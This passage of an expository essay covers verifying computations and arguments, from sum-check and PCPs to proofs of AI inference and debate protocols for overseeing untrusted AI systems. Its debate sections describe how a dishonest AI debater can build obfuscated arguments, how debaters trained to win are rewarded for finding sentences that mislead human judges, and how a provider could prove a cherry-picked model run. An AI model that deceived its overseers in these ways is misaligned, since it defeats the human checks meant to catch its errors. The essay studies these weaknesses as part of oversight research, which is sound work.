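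Suppose the prover had claimed 12 instead. The true expression, 5*x* + 3, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 6*x* + 3. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these meet at *x* = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last round the verifier computes *g* itself and finds the discrepancy. The prover must send each line before it learns the next random number, because otherwise it could choose a line that meets the true one at that number.

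The protocol saves nothing when there are only four values to add. With 30 variables there are about a billion, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of *g*. In practice, both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is near 2⁶¹ and *g* contains no squares or higher powers of a variable, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability less than one in 10¹⁶.

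Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built an interactive proof for ordinary computations, in which a server runs a program for a client and proves that the result is right. It arranges the computation into layers of additions and multiplications. Sum-check turns a claim about the final layer into a claim about the layer before it, and this repeats until the claim is about the input, which the client has. The server's work stays polynomial, and the client needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

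### One reliable PC and a herd of supercomputers

The idea of checking enormous proofs this way is older than the PCP theorem. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) was partly concerned with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof was then estimated at 15,000 pages. Members of a large team had each proved some of its lemmas, and it seemed doubtful that any one person had checked them all. Babai and colleagues showed how to convert any formal proof into a "transparent" one that a checker can verify in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. The checker is a small program and the only part of the system that has to be reliable, so one trustworthy PC could monitor many supercomputers running untested software.

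The system also requires an error-correcting encoding of the theorem. Otherwise, a checker that reads only a few symbols of a long statement could miss a small change in it, and the prover could supply a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. The checker can read a short statement in full, but a statement that a tape holds the correct output of a long computation is as long as the tape.

A method that is efficient by the 1991 bounds can still be impractical. For any positive *ε*, converting a proof of length *N* takes time *N*¹⁺*ᵋ*, and the checker's time is log *N* raised to a power that grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. Suppose *N* is a billion, so that log *N* is about 30, and the power is exactly 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the conversion takes only about 8*N* steps, but the bound for the checker is 30¹⁰, or roughly 600 trillion, steps, far more than reading the whole proof would take. With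 *ε* = 1, the checker needs 30 steps, but the conversion takes 10¹⁸. Later constructions improved on this trade-off.

### Succinct cryptographic arguments

A PCP verifier may need to read only a few bits, but somebody still has to store the whole proof where the verifier can access it. Joe Kilian removed this requirement with cryptography. A *hash function* turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. The prover splits the encoded proof into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. The prover sends this hash to the verifier and then cannot change the proof without breaking the hash function.

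The verifier then names a few random positions. For each one, the prover sends the block and the hashes that connect it to the top. With a trillion blocks there are 40 levels, so 32-byte hashes add about 1,300 bytes per position. Silvio Micali also removed the need for this exchange by having the prover calculate the positions from the top hash.

Cryptographers call such a system an *argument* rather than a proof, because a false claim can have an argument that would be accepted but is too hard to find. An argument is *succinct* if it is much shorter than the certificate behind it. According to ZKProof (2020), sum-check alone isn't succinct, and there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can be succinct for every claim with a short certificate. Combining sum-check with cryptographic commitments makes the argument succinct and can also make it *zero-knowledge*, so that it reveals nothing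 except that the claim is true. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) follows this line of work from complexity theory to today's zero-knowledge systems.

A prover that works out its own questions can retry until it gets ones it can pass. If the positions that come from one top hash would expose an error, it can alter an unimportant block to get new ones. A one-in-a-million chance of passing is safe when a verifier asks the questions once, but a computer can make a million attempts in seconds. Designers therefore aim for a much smaller chance, such as one in 2¹⁰⁰, at which a cheating prover would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

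### Proving what a neural network computed

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes these protocols as a way for an untrusted prover to guarantee that it performed a requested computation correctly. Running a neural network is one such computation, and it consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, a verifier picks a random column of numbers *v*, multiplies it by *B* and the result by *A*, and compares the outcome with *C* × *v*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes three million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime, the check almost always detects even a single wrong entry in *C*.

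In a proof of inference, the provider of an AI model first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With each answer, it then supplies a succinct argument that the network with these weights produces this output from the given input. A customer who pays for a large model can check that the provider has not substituted a cheaper one, and the provider can keep the weights secret.

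The proof certifies only the computation. If a customer asks for the capital of Australia and the model outputs "Sydney", the provider can prove that the model output "Sydney". For an AI-written market analysis, such a proof would show which model wrote it but would give no evidence that the analysis is correct.

Even the claim about the computation needs careful wording. Providers often add their own instructions before the customer's question, and a model usually picks its words partly at random. If the certified claim leaves out those instructions or lets the provider choose the random numbers, the provider can run the model many times and prove the run it likes best. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, while neural networks mostly use decimals of limited precision, so the network in the proof may be a rounded version of the one the provider normally runs.

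The customer can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes the prover a lot of computation. A network with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for every word or word fragment it generates, so a 500-fragment answer takes about four trillion, and the proof has to cover them all. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as running the model, an answer that took ten seconds to generate takes nearly three hours to prove. A customer who has the weights and a large enough computer would do better to rerun the model with the same random numbers.

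### What the prover must bring

All these methods start from a precisely stated claim, so checking a PCP cannot detect whether the theorem was mistranslated into that statement.

The prover also needs a complete proof, or a complete record of the computation, before it can encode anything. If a plausible argument has one unproved step, the prover has no solution to the equations to put in the tables. Most reports cannot be checked this way because they contain steps that follow no formal rule an encoding could test. An analyst can encode the arithmetic in a market analysis, but not the step from "these 50 shops raised their prices" to "prices will rise across the country".

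Someone who reads a few bits of a PCP learns that a proof exists, but not why the theorem is true. Each bit she reads is a sum over scattered parts of the original proof and doesn't correspond to any step of the reasoning. If the check passes, Babai and colleagues guarantee only that the theorem has a correct proof and that a simple procedure can repair the written one, which may still contain errors.

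### When a kernel is enough

An anonymous commenter on a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity wrote that Lean had made the PCP theorem obsolete, at least for checking proofs. That is about right for a mathematician who has the proof file and a decent computer. Lean's kernel checks every line, so it needs no PCP encoding and doesn't risk missing an error through unlucky random sampling.

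Producing the encoding also takes computation, which can outweigh the checking it saves. Suppose a succinct argument that the Fermat proof builds correctly took 1,000 times as much computation to produce as the six-hour build on 96 cores. The same machine would need about 250 days, so the argument would save work overall only if more than about a thousand people would otherwise repeat the build.

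A succinct argument is more useful when the checker has a phone or a small chip instead of 96 cores, or when many people need to check the same result. It also lets a prover show outsiders that it has a proof without publishing it, whereas they would need to see the file to check it with a kernel. And it works for long computations that nobody would write out as a formal proof, such as running a neural network.

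A succinct argument does not protect against bugs in the kernel. Babai and colleagues point out that their method checks the computation as the user has specified it. If the specification is "this version of Lean's kernel accepts a proof of this theorem", then a sound argument could have certified the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, because that version did accept it. The code that checks the argument and the mathematics behind it can also contain errors, which is one reason to formalise that mathematics, as *the PCP Theorem in Lean* sets out to do. After a soundness fix to the kernel, someone who kept only the succinct argument, and not the exported proof, has to ask the prover for a new argument.

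## Arguments whose steps need human judgement

A kernel can check a step only if an exact rule determines whether the step is valid. No such rule determines whether a clause in a contract protects the client, or whether a medical study is careful enough to rely on, so a person has to judge. An AI-written contract may contain a thousand such clauses, and a lawyer who judges every one saves little work by having an AI system write it. She would like to judge a few and still trust the rest.

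### Human judgement as an oracle

Computer scientists model this situation with an *oracle*, a source that answers questions in a single step without revealing how it reaches the answers. Here the oracle stands for human judgement, and the task is a computation that performs most steps itself and sends the rest to the oracle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The statistical analysis is ordinary computation, but "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?" is a question for the oracle. The prover, a powerful AI system that the user has no reason to trust, does the whole review and predicts how people would answer each such question. The verifier can ask real people, but only a few times.

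PCPs and interactive proofs do not solve this problem, because they turn the steps of a computation into algebra and nobody can write equations for a lawyer's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem and the main theorem on interactive proofs are false for computations that can query an arbitrary oracle. For example, suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and the lawyer judges 20. If one of the other 980 is bad, a dishonest prover can send her the same messages that an honest prover would send about a good contract, and her 20 judgements will also be the same.

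### Judging each piece alone

An older and less formal idea is *factored cognition*, solving a hard problem by dividing it into small tasks, each of which a person or AI system can do without seeing the rest. Ought relies on a similar division when it argues for supervising steps instead of outcomes.

Some systems are only partly decomposed. In one version of Ought's hypothetical business adviser, the system imitates decisions that people approved in advance, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose between options that look equally good. The supervisor can judge the options but not how the predictor ranks them.

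Both ideas assume that a hard question breaks into pieces that people can judge separately, and that their judgements combine into a reliable answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2020 by showing each judge only one step of an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that this method flagged some invalid arguments, but that judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

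### Two opponents and one disputed point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to choose which piece of an argument a person should judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each attacking the other's weakest point, until the dispute is narrow enough for a human to decide who won.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function on that input, and the critic objects to one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the live system runs.

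The same narrowing works for a computation of a million steps. The first debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error. The critic picks a half, and the debaters repeat the process on it. After about 20 rounds, one step is left for the judge to check.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with polynomial time can use debate to settle any question that a computer can settle with polynomial memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. Without such power, the critic may not know which half of the computation contains the error. The evidence was also slight in 2018, when *AI safety via debate* reported only a basic experiment with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and described debate in ordinary language as a proposal.

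Later experiments used human and AI judges. Zhang and colleagues report that judges were more accurate when they heard two AI systems debate than when they questioned a single AI adviser, which was assigned the wrong answer half the time. This is evidence that having an opponent helps, but it does not show that a judge who hears a debate is reliable.

### A fixed number of human judgements

*Doubly-efficient debate* works with debaters of limited computing power, provided that one of them can write out its reasoning in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a simple protocol for it:

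1. The first debater carries out the task and writes down every step, including its predictions of human judgements.
2. The second debater names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, and asks a person if the step needs a judgement.

If the final answer is wrong, some step must be wrong, and an honest critic can find the first error by redoing the work. If the answer is right and the first debater was honest, the critic loses no matter which step it names.

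Suppose the task takes *T* steps and each question to a person has length *l*. By the theorem, the debaters need time of order *T* log *T*, the verifier needs time of order *l* log *T*, and the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem allows *cross-examination*, in which the verifier and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater, and the copies cannot communicate.

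This guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- People always give the same answer to the same question.
- The debaters can predict those answers accurately.
- The full reasoning is short enough for the debaters to write out, and a person with enough time could have verified it all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues relax the first assumption by treating each human answer as random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. In the caffeine review, the first debater might leave out a study and state that three in four people would call it flawed. If the critic disputes this, the verifier asks a group of raters, and the first debater wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters. When the computation needs a single answer to continue, each debater supplies a random number and the sum determines the answer, so neither can control the result.

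The random version needs another condition, because small errors in many predicted probabilities can add up to a large error in the result. A task is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of "yes" by at most *x* for every question changes the probability that the whole task ends in "yes" by at most *K* times *x*. An average of many judgements has a *K* of about 1, while an argument that needs 1,000 judgements all to be right can have a *K* of about 1,000. The number of human judgements grows in proportion to *K*². The correct side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repetition can raise.

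The number of samples of human opinion can be fixed and still be large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the written protocol gives about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. This is a poor estimate of how many debate would need in practice, because constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary and the Lean formalisation of this theorem uses different ones. But with a figure this large, the theorem alone does not make debate practical.

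### One bad step in a hundred

If debaters must write out all their reasoning, debate is limited to arguments they have time to write. Researchers originally hoped to check much larger arguments by expanding only the disputed parts. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with human debaters and judges that made this hope look too optimistic.

Suppose a debater gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion, and exactly one step is wrong. The critic knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the bad step. If it names a step at random, it loses 99 times in 100, because the judge finds nothing wrong with that step. It could instead say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. A judge who checks five random steps has only a 5% chance of finding the error, and so usually cannot tell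 the flawed argument from a correct one.

An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither its author nor its critic can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number *X* and argue that no prime below *X* divides RSA-2048, and that no prime from *X* up to the square root of RSA-2048 does either. One of these steps is false, but a critic who could always tell which one could use that ability to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard.

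In the physics debates, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater starts from the wrong answer and supports it with a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater then defends that subclaim with another chosen in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

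Honest arguments for the same kind of question were also long. Two of them had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for other tricks, but not for obfuscated arguments. For example, a debater can make a vague claim and decide what it meant only after the critic attacks it. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the critic question a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued.

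### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The critic, an estimator named Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

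Bob can answer the bad 100-step argument by giving every step a probability of 99%. Alice does not know which step is wrong either, so she cannot show that any of his numbers is mistaken. On average, one step in a hundred would then be wrong, so his numbers do not establish her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice.

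However, Bob can give the same numbers for a sound 100-step argument. Alice may know that every step is right, but she gains very little by showing that a 99% should have been 100%. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, one where small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly affect whether the conclusion holds. If she can find a stable decomposition and solve its subproblems, she wins against any Bob. If every decomposition she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true.

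So instability makes the protocol less useful but does not make it accept false claims. However, the guarantee against false claims is an average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's. An early version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

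### How many errors a conclusion can survive

Stability depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims. Suppose a conclusion rests on 100 subclaims and holds if most of them are true. One mistake in judging a subclaim makes no difference if 70 are true, but can overturn the conclusion if only 51 are. If the conclusion instead holds when an even number of the subclaims are true, one mistake changes the result whatever the other 99 answers are.

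*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how this determines how much checking is needed. Suppose Alice says that 70 of the 100 subclaims are true. If no more than 50 are in fact true, at least 20 of her 70 "true" answers are wrong. Bob does not need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 70 at random, he has at least a 20/70 chance, about 29%, of picking a wrong one.

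| The conclusion holds if | Subclaims Alice calls true | Wrong answers if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one subclaim is true | 70 | All 70 | 100% |
| Most subclaims are true | 70 | At least 20 | At least 29% |
| Most subclaims are true | 51 | At least 1 | At least 2% |
| All subclaims are true | 100 | At least 1 | At least 1% |
| An even number are true | Any even number | At least 1 | At least 1% |

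The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, written *ρ*. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of errors that would change the conclusion add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is *ρ*. In the 70-to-30 case, each of the 70 subclaims gets a weight of 1/20, so *ρ* = 3.5. If errors have changed the conclusion and Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of finding a wrong answer.

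In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob first computes *ρ* for Alice's breakdown, and Alice loses at once if *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and Alice breaks it down in turn. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Each run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/*ρᵈ*.

Suppose each claim rests on 99 subclaims, there are three levels, and *ρ* is at most 4. The argument then has 970,299 subclaims at the bottom level, but each run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. Doing 293 runs, which takes at most 293 human judgements, raises that chance to at least 99%. If every subclaim had to be true, *ρ* would be 99 and random checking would save nothing. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same case with a single human judgement, but the debaters would first have to work through all 970,299 subclaims.

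The new protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. It works for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to find a breakdown with a low *ρ* and answer every subclaim in it correctly.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. When all the questions at the bottom are different, any reliable checker needs on the order of *ρᵈ* answers. Interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the internal structure of the computation, but a protocol would need something like the source code of human judgement to do the same here. The paper reports no experiments.

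### One prover and random spot checks

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of them honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and use a single prover instead. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system can work for every task that uses an oracle. They therefore assume that the task is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to some fraction *ε* of the human answers are wrong.

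In the most efficient version for robust tasks, the prover uses a tree of hashes to commit to a list of every question and answer. It then gives a succinct argument that the task, run with these answers, produces the claimed result. The verifier opens a number of random entries proportional to 1/*ε* and checks their answers against human judgement.

Suppose a task uses 10,000 human judgements, and its result can change only if more than 5% of them (500) are wrong. If the result is false, 90 random checks of the listed answers have a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. This guarantee holds only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Another version by Chen and colleagues doesn't have this restriction, but it takes more work to verify.

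If a task is not robust but its oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs only one query. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for a person's judgement.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

A human reviewer can also carry out a check wrongly. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single AI system about one claim. Each check the claim passes adds evidence, and she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a preset threshold. She rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds.

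The probability of ever accepting a false claim provably stays below a chosen level, whatever the AI system answers. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the system answers adequately and that the reviewer checks correctly. More checks therefore protect better against false claims, but also create more opportunities to reject a true one.

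Suppose each check has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a false claim, allowing for the reviewer's mistakes. If she accepts a claim only after it passes eleven checks, her chance of accepting a false claim is below 5%. If she wrongly fails a true claim in 1% of checks, a true claim passes all eleven about 90% of the time. But if a check exposes a false claim only one time in 100, as when a schedule has one conflict among 100 requirements, she needs 299 checks to get below the same 5%, and a true claim passes them all only about 5% of the time.

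The theorems hold only if the application supplies valid limits on both kinds of error. For a schedule, choosing the requirement at random limits how often a false claim can pass one check, but most reports provide no such limit. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues do not provide one either. These were simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second AI system in place of the human reviewer. Answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

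### Learning what the judge will accept

The debate theorems mostly describe debaters that already know how people would judge each question, but in training, debaters have to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which debaters face a new question each round, propose an answer and argue about it. They then hear the judge's verdict but never the true answer.

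A critic trained only to keep its worst-case losses low may have no reason to argue, because in the worst case it faces arguments that nobody can refute and loses every round whatever it says. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which such a critic goes along with the proposer. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with a wrong answer that the critic could have refuted, which makes every later answer wrong too. Scoring the critic only against what it could have won fixes this example. In another example, however, opponents scored that way can still get half the questions wrong, while debaters that cooperate get at most one wrong.

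Wrong verdicts can do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. For any number *d*, there are problems in which cooperating debaters can keep to at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but *k* wrong verdicts can force on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes. In standard online learning, the learner sees the answer after each round, and if *k* of those answers are wrong, the learner need not make many more than *k* extra mistakes over a long run. These worst-case constructions do not predict how much harm real judges' errors would do, but they are a reason to doubt that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce a model that is right 99% of the time.

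### What the theorems assume about people

Asking several people does not remove errors that they share. Chen and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a question or taking a majority of several people's answers can make many tasks robust. If five raters each err on 10% of questions independently, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if one question in ten contains a sentence that misleads every rater, the majority is wrong on all of those questions, however many raters there are. Training a debater to win rewards it for finding such sentences.

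The theorems for doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover protocols can hold even when people misjudge steps, because their models define correct answers by human judgement. If four in five people would approve a bad clause in a contract, a debater that predicts 80% approval has predicted correctly. The protocol then certifies that people would have approved the contract if they had judged every step. This is weaker evidence that the contract is sound when people tend to get those steps wrong.

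An oracle's answer also depends only on the question it receives, but a person's judgement of a step often depends on what else they know. For example, the multiplication in the vaccine report looks right to a reviewer who doesn't know that its two figures describe different groups. A debater can include this context in the question, but someone has to know which context matters. In doubly-efficient debate, the verifier's work grows with the length of the question, so if the question includes the whole report, she has to read the whole report.

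Finally, some correct answers may have no argument that a layperson can check in a reasonable time. An experienced doctor may be justifiably 90% confident that a rash is harmless because she has seen thousands of rashes. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justify such confidence far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI system that has learned from millions of cases may be in the same position. Debating the steps of an argument then gives the user little help, and she may have to use the system's record on other cases to decide whether to trust its answer.

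## How sound steps can make a wrong argument or report

A critic in a debate wins by finding a bad step. If a complete deduction starts from true premises and reaches a false conclusion, at least one step must be bad, though in an obfuscated argument nobody can feasibly find it. But a report in ordinary prose can reach a false conclusion even when every sentence is true, or at least reasonable to believe, and no single inference looks wrong to a careful reader.

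Even in mathematics, where sound steps guarantee a true conclusion, a proof with a bad step can still reach one. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. Greiffenhagen, writing on how mathematicians check papers, counts Kempe's proof among many famous mistakes and cites a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Anecdotes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggest that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than flawed proofs of false ones. If so, mathematicians must be judging claims partly by something other than a check of each line.

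### Arguments that prove too much

In an essay on errors in mathematical papers, Terence Tao distinguishes "local" errors from "global" ones. A local error is in a particular place, such as a division by a quantity that might be zero, and a reader can find it by going through the paper line by line. A global error is in the strategy, and a reader can often detect it without finding a bad line. One way is to check whether the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. If it would, the argument must fail somewhere.

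The Collatz conjecture is that you will reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1. One tempting argument for it fails. After each tripling you can halve the result twice on average, so each round multiplies a number by about 3/4, and the argument concludes that every sequence shrinks until it reaches 1. The averages are the same if you subtract 1 instead of adding it, so the argument would also prove that these sequences always reach 1. But under that rule 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, so the sequence repeats and never reaches 1.

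The counterexample also helps locate the bad step. The loop from 5 has two triplings but only three halvings, while the average would be four. The argument took an average over all numbers and applied it to each sequence. Someone reading line by line could easily miss this, since the average is correct.

A reader can test an argument by checking whether the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. This test isn't local, because she has to see what the argument as a whole relies on. But it can be quick, since one known counterexample is enough and she doesn't have to verify any steps. For a report, she can apply the reasoning to a case whose outcome is known. If the argument for a tram line in one city would also have favoured a line that another city closed for lack of passengers, it has left something out. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a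 bad argument may not lead to any other conclusion known to be false.

Tao doubts that AI systems have the instinct behind such tests. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he says that their flawed proofs often look perfect, and that the systems lack a person's sense that something doesn't add up. The AI proofs in Lean don't show whether this has changed, because Lean's kernel rejected the bad attempts.

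### Small doubts add up

Call the probability that a statement is false its *uncertainty*, written *U*. For a valid argument from premises *P*₁, …, *Pₙ* to a conclusion *C*,

*U*(*C*) ≤ *U*(*P*₁) + … + *U*(*Pₙ*).

If all the premises of a valid argument are true, so is the conclusion. The conclusion can therefore be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. This bound is the first main result of the philosopher Ernest Adams's probability logic, although Patrick Suppes proved it earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

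| Premises, each 99% likely | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Chance that all premises are true, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97% |
| 30 | 70% | 74% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% |
| 300 | 0% | 5% |

The conclusion may be more likely than these figures, because it can be true for reasons the argument doesn't mention. But the guarantee cannot be improved in general. Adams and Levine state in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of theirs, up to a limit of 1. For example, in a raffle with 100 tickets and one winner, the statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on are each 99% likely, but together they imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. A reviewer who judged each statement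 separately would have good reason to accept it.

Adams and Levine propose redundancy as a remedy for the uncertainty that builds up in long arguments. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 10, so we have no guarantee that the conclusion is true. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it can fail only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong.

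A refined version of the theorem gives each premise a weight. Here the weight is 1/30, one divided by the number of answers that must be wrong together. The conclusion's uncertainty is then at most 629 × 1% × 1/30, or about 21%. Li and colleagues use the same kind of weight in their debate protocol to decide which subclaim to check.

The 21% limit holds however the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance of 30 or more errors is below one in a billion. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but only an assumption of independence justifies relying on it. That assumption is doubtful for an AI-written report, where one misread data file can produce 30 wrong answers.

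A *premise ledger* would show how doubt accumulates. For each conclusion, the author lists every premise it depends on, estimates how uncertain each premise is, and keeps a running total of the uncertainty. If an inference is itself doubtful, the author adds it as another premise, such as "if these findings hold, the recommendation follows". The forum post *Making Reasoning Obviously Locally Correct* also argues for tracking uncertainty claim by claim, but warns that this is a lot of work and may be worthwhile only for important decisions.

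A reviewer can check a premise ledger line by line, so the check remains local. However, the total is only as accurate as the estimates, and it leaves out any premise that nobody listed. To list the missing premise in the vaccine report, the author would have had to notice that she was treating the clinic's patients and the district's residents as the same group.

### The preface paradox

An author has checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. But readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Makinson (1965) points out in *The Paradox of the Preface* that she seems entirely rational, yet her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

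Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational without the whole set being rational. He admits that this is unwelcome, because the author would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational, although she has no particular reason to give up any one of them. Philosophers have debated the paradox ever since, as *Beliefs and Probabilities* (2023) notes. Some deny that a person who rationally believes two statements must also believe them jointly. Cevolani, in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, argues that one can rationally accept a whole that is probably false if it is close to the truth.

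The author's position makes sense in terms of probability. If her book makes 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, she should expect about three errors, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Similarly, a reviewer who checks 300 statements in an AI-written report and finds each one credible can reasonably rely on any one of them, but she shouldn't certify that the report contains no errors.

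By Cevolani's standard, a reader could still accept a market analysis with three small errors if correcting them would leave its advice much the same. If one false statement is enough to defeat an argument that a reactor cannot overheat, the standard doesn't suit that argument.

### Words and assumptions that shift

Suppose an AI-written report recommends that a health service pay for a new heart drug. It cites a trial in which the drug was effective and a study showing that effective heart drugs save more than they cost, and it concludes that the drug will save money. In the trial, "effective" meant lowering cholesterol, but in the cost study it meant preventing heart attacks. Both citations are accurate and the argument looks valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a drug might lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks.

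Assumptions can change between steps even when every word keeps its meaning. In one chapter of a business plan, a lamp costs £8 to make, assuming the factory makes 100,000 a year. In a later chapter, customers will pay £12 for it, assuming only 20,000 a year go on sale. Each chapter may be right, but the plan's profit of £4 a lamp combines the cost at the larger output with the price at the smaller one. At 20,000 lamps a year, each might cost £15 to make. Engineers meet the same problem at the interfaces between components.

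*Fixed definitions* can catch both errors. The author puts every definition and assumption in one shared list, and each chapter uses the entries exactly as written. With the definitions written out, the report's two statements become "the drug lowers cholesterol" and "drugs that prevent heart attacks save money," and a reader can see that they don't connect. This check is local because the reviewer compares one use with one entry at a time. It works for the same reason that assigning a single height to each corner exposes the impossible staircase.

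*Making Reasoning Obviously Locally Correct* draws on a naming convention recommended by the programmer Joel Spolsky. Text that a stranger types into a website may contain malicious code, so programmers name it differently from text they have made safe. A line that stores unsafe text under a "safe" name is then visibly wrong, even if the program never publishes that text. A report could likewise replace "effective" with "cholesterol-effective" and "heart-attack-effective". But someone first has to suspect that "effective" has two meanings, and people rarely suspect this of familiar words.

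### True statements that mislead together

A report on a reading scheme describes five schools where test scores rose, and all five descriptions are accurate. The scheme ran in twenty schools, and scores fell in the other fifteen. Checking the five descriptions more carefully won't reveal this, because the report leaves out the other schools' results.

A *coverage check* compares the report with a list of everything it should include. The reviewer looks for the result from each of the twenty schools in turn. This check is local, but the list must come from a source other than the report's author, who might otherwise leave the same fifteen schools off it.

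A report can mislead through the order in which it presents events, even if every event happened and none is left out. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman named Amy, whose partner Mike was violent. They broke up, and she later went out with another man. A retelling that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence.

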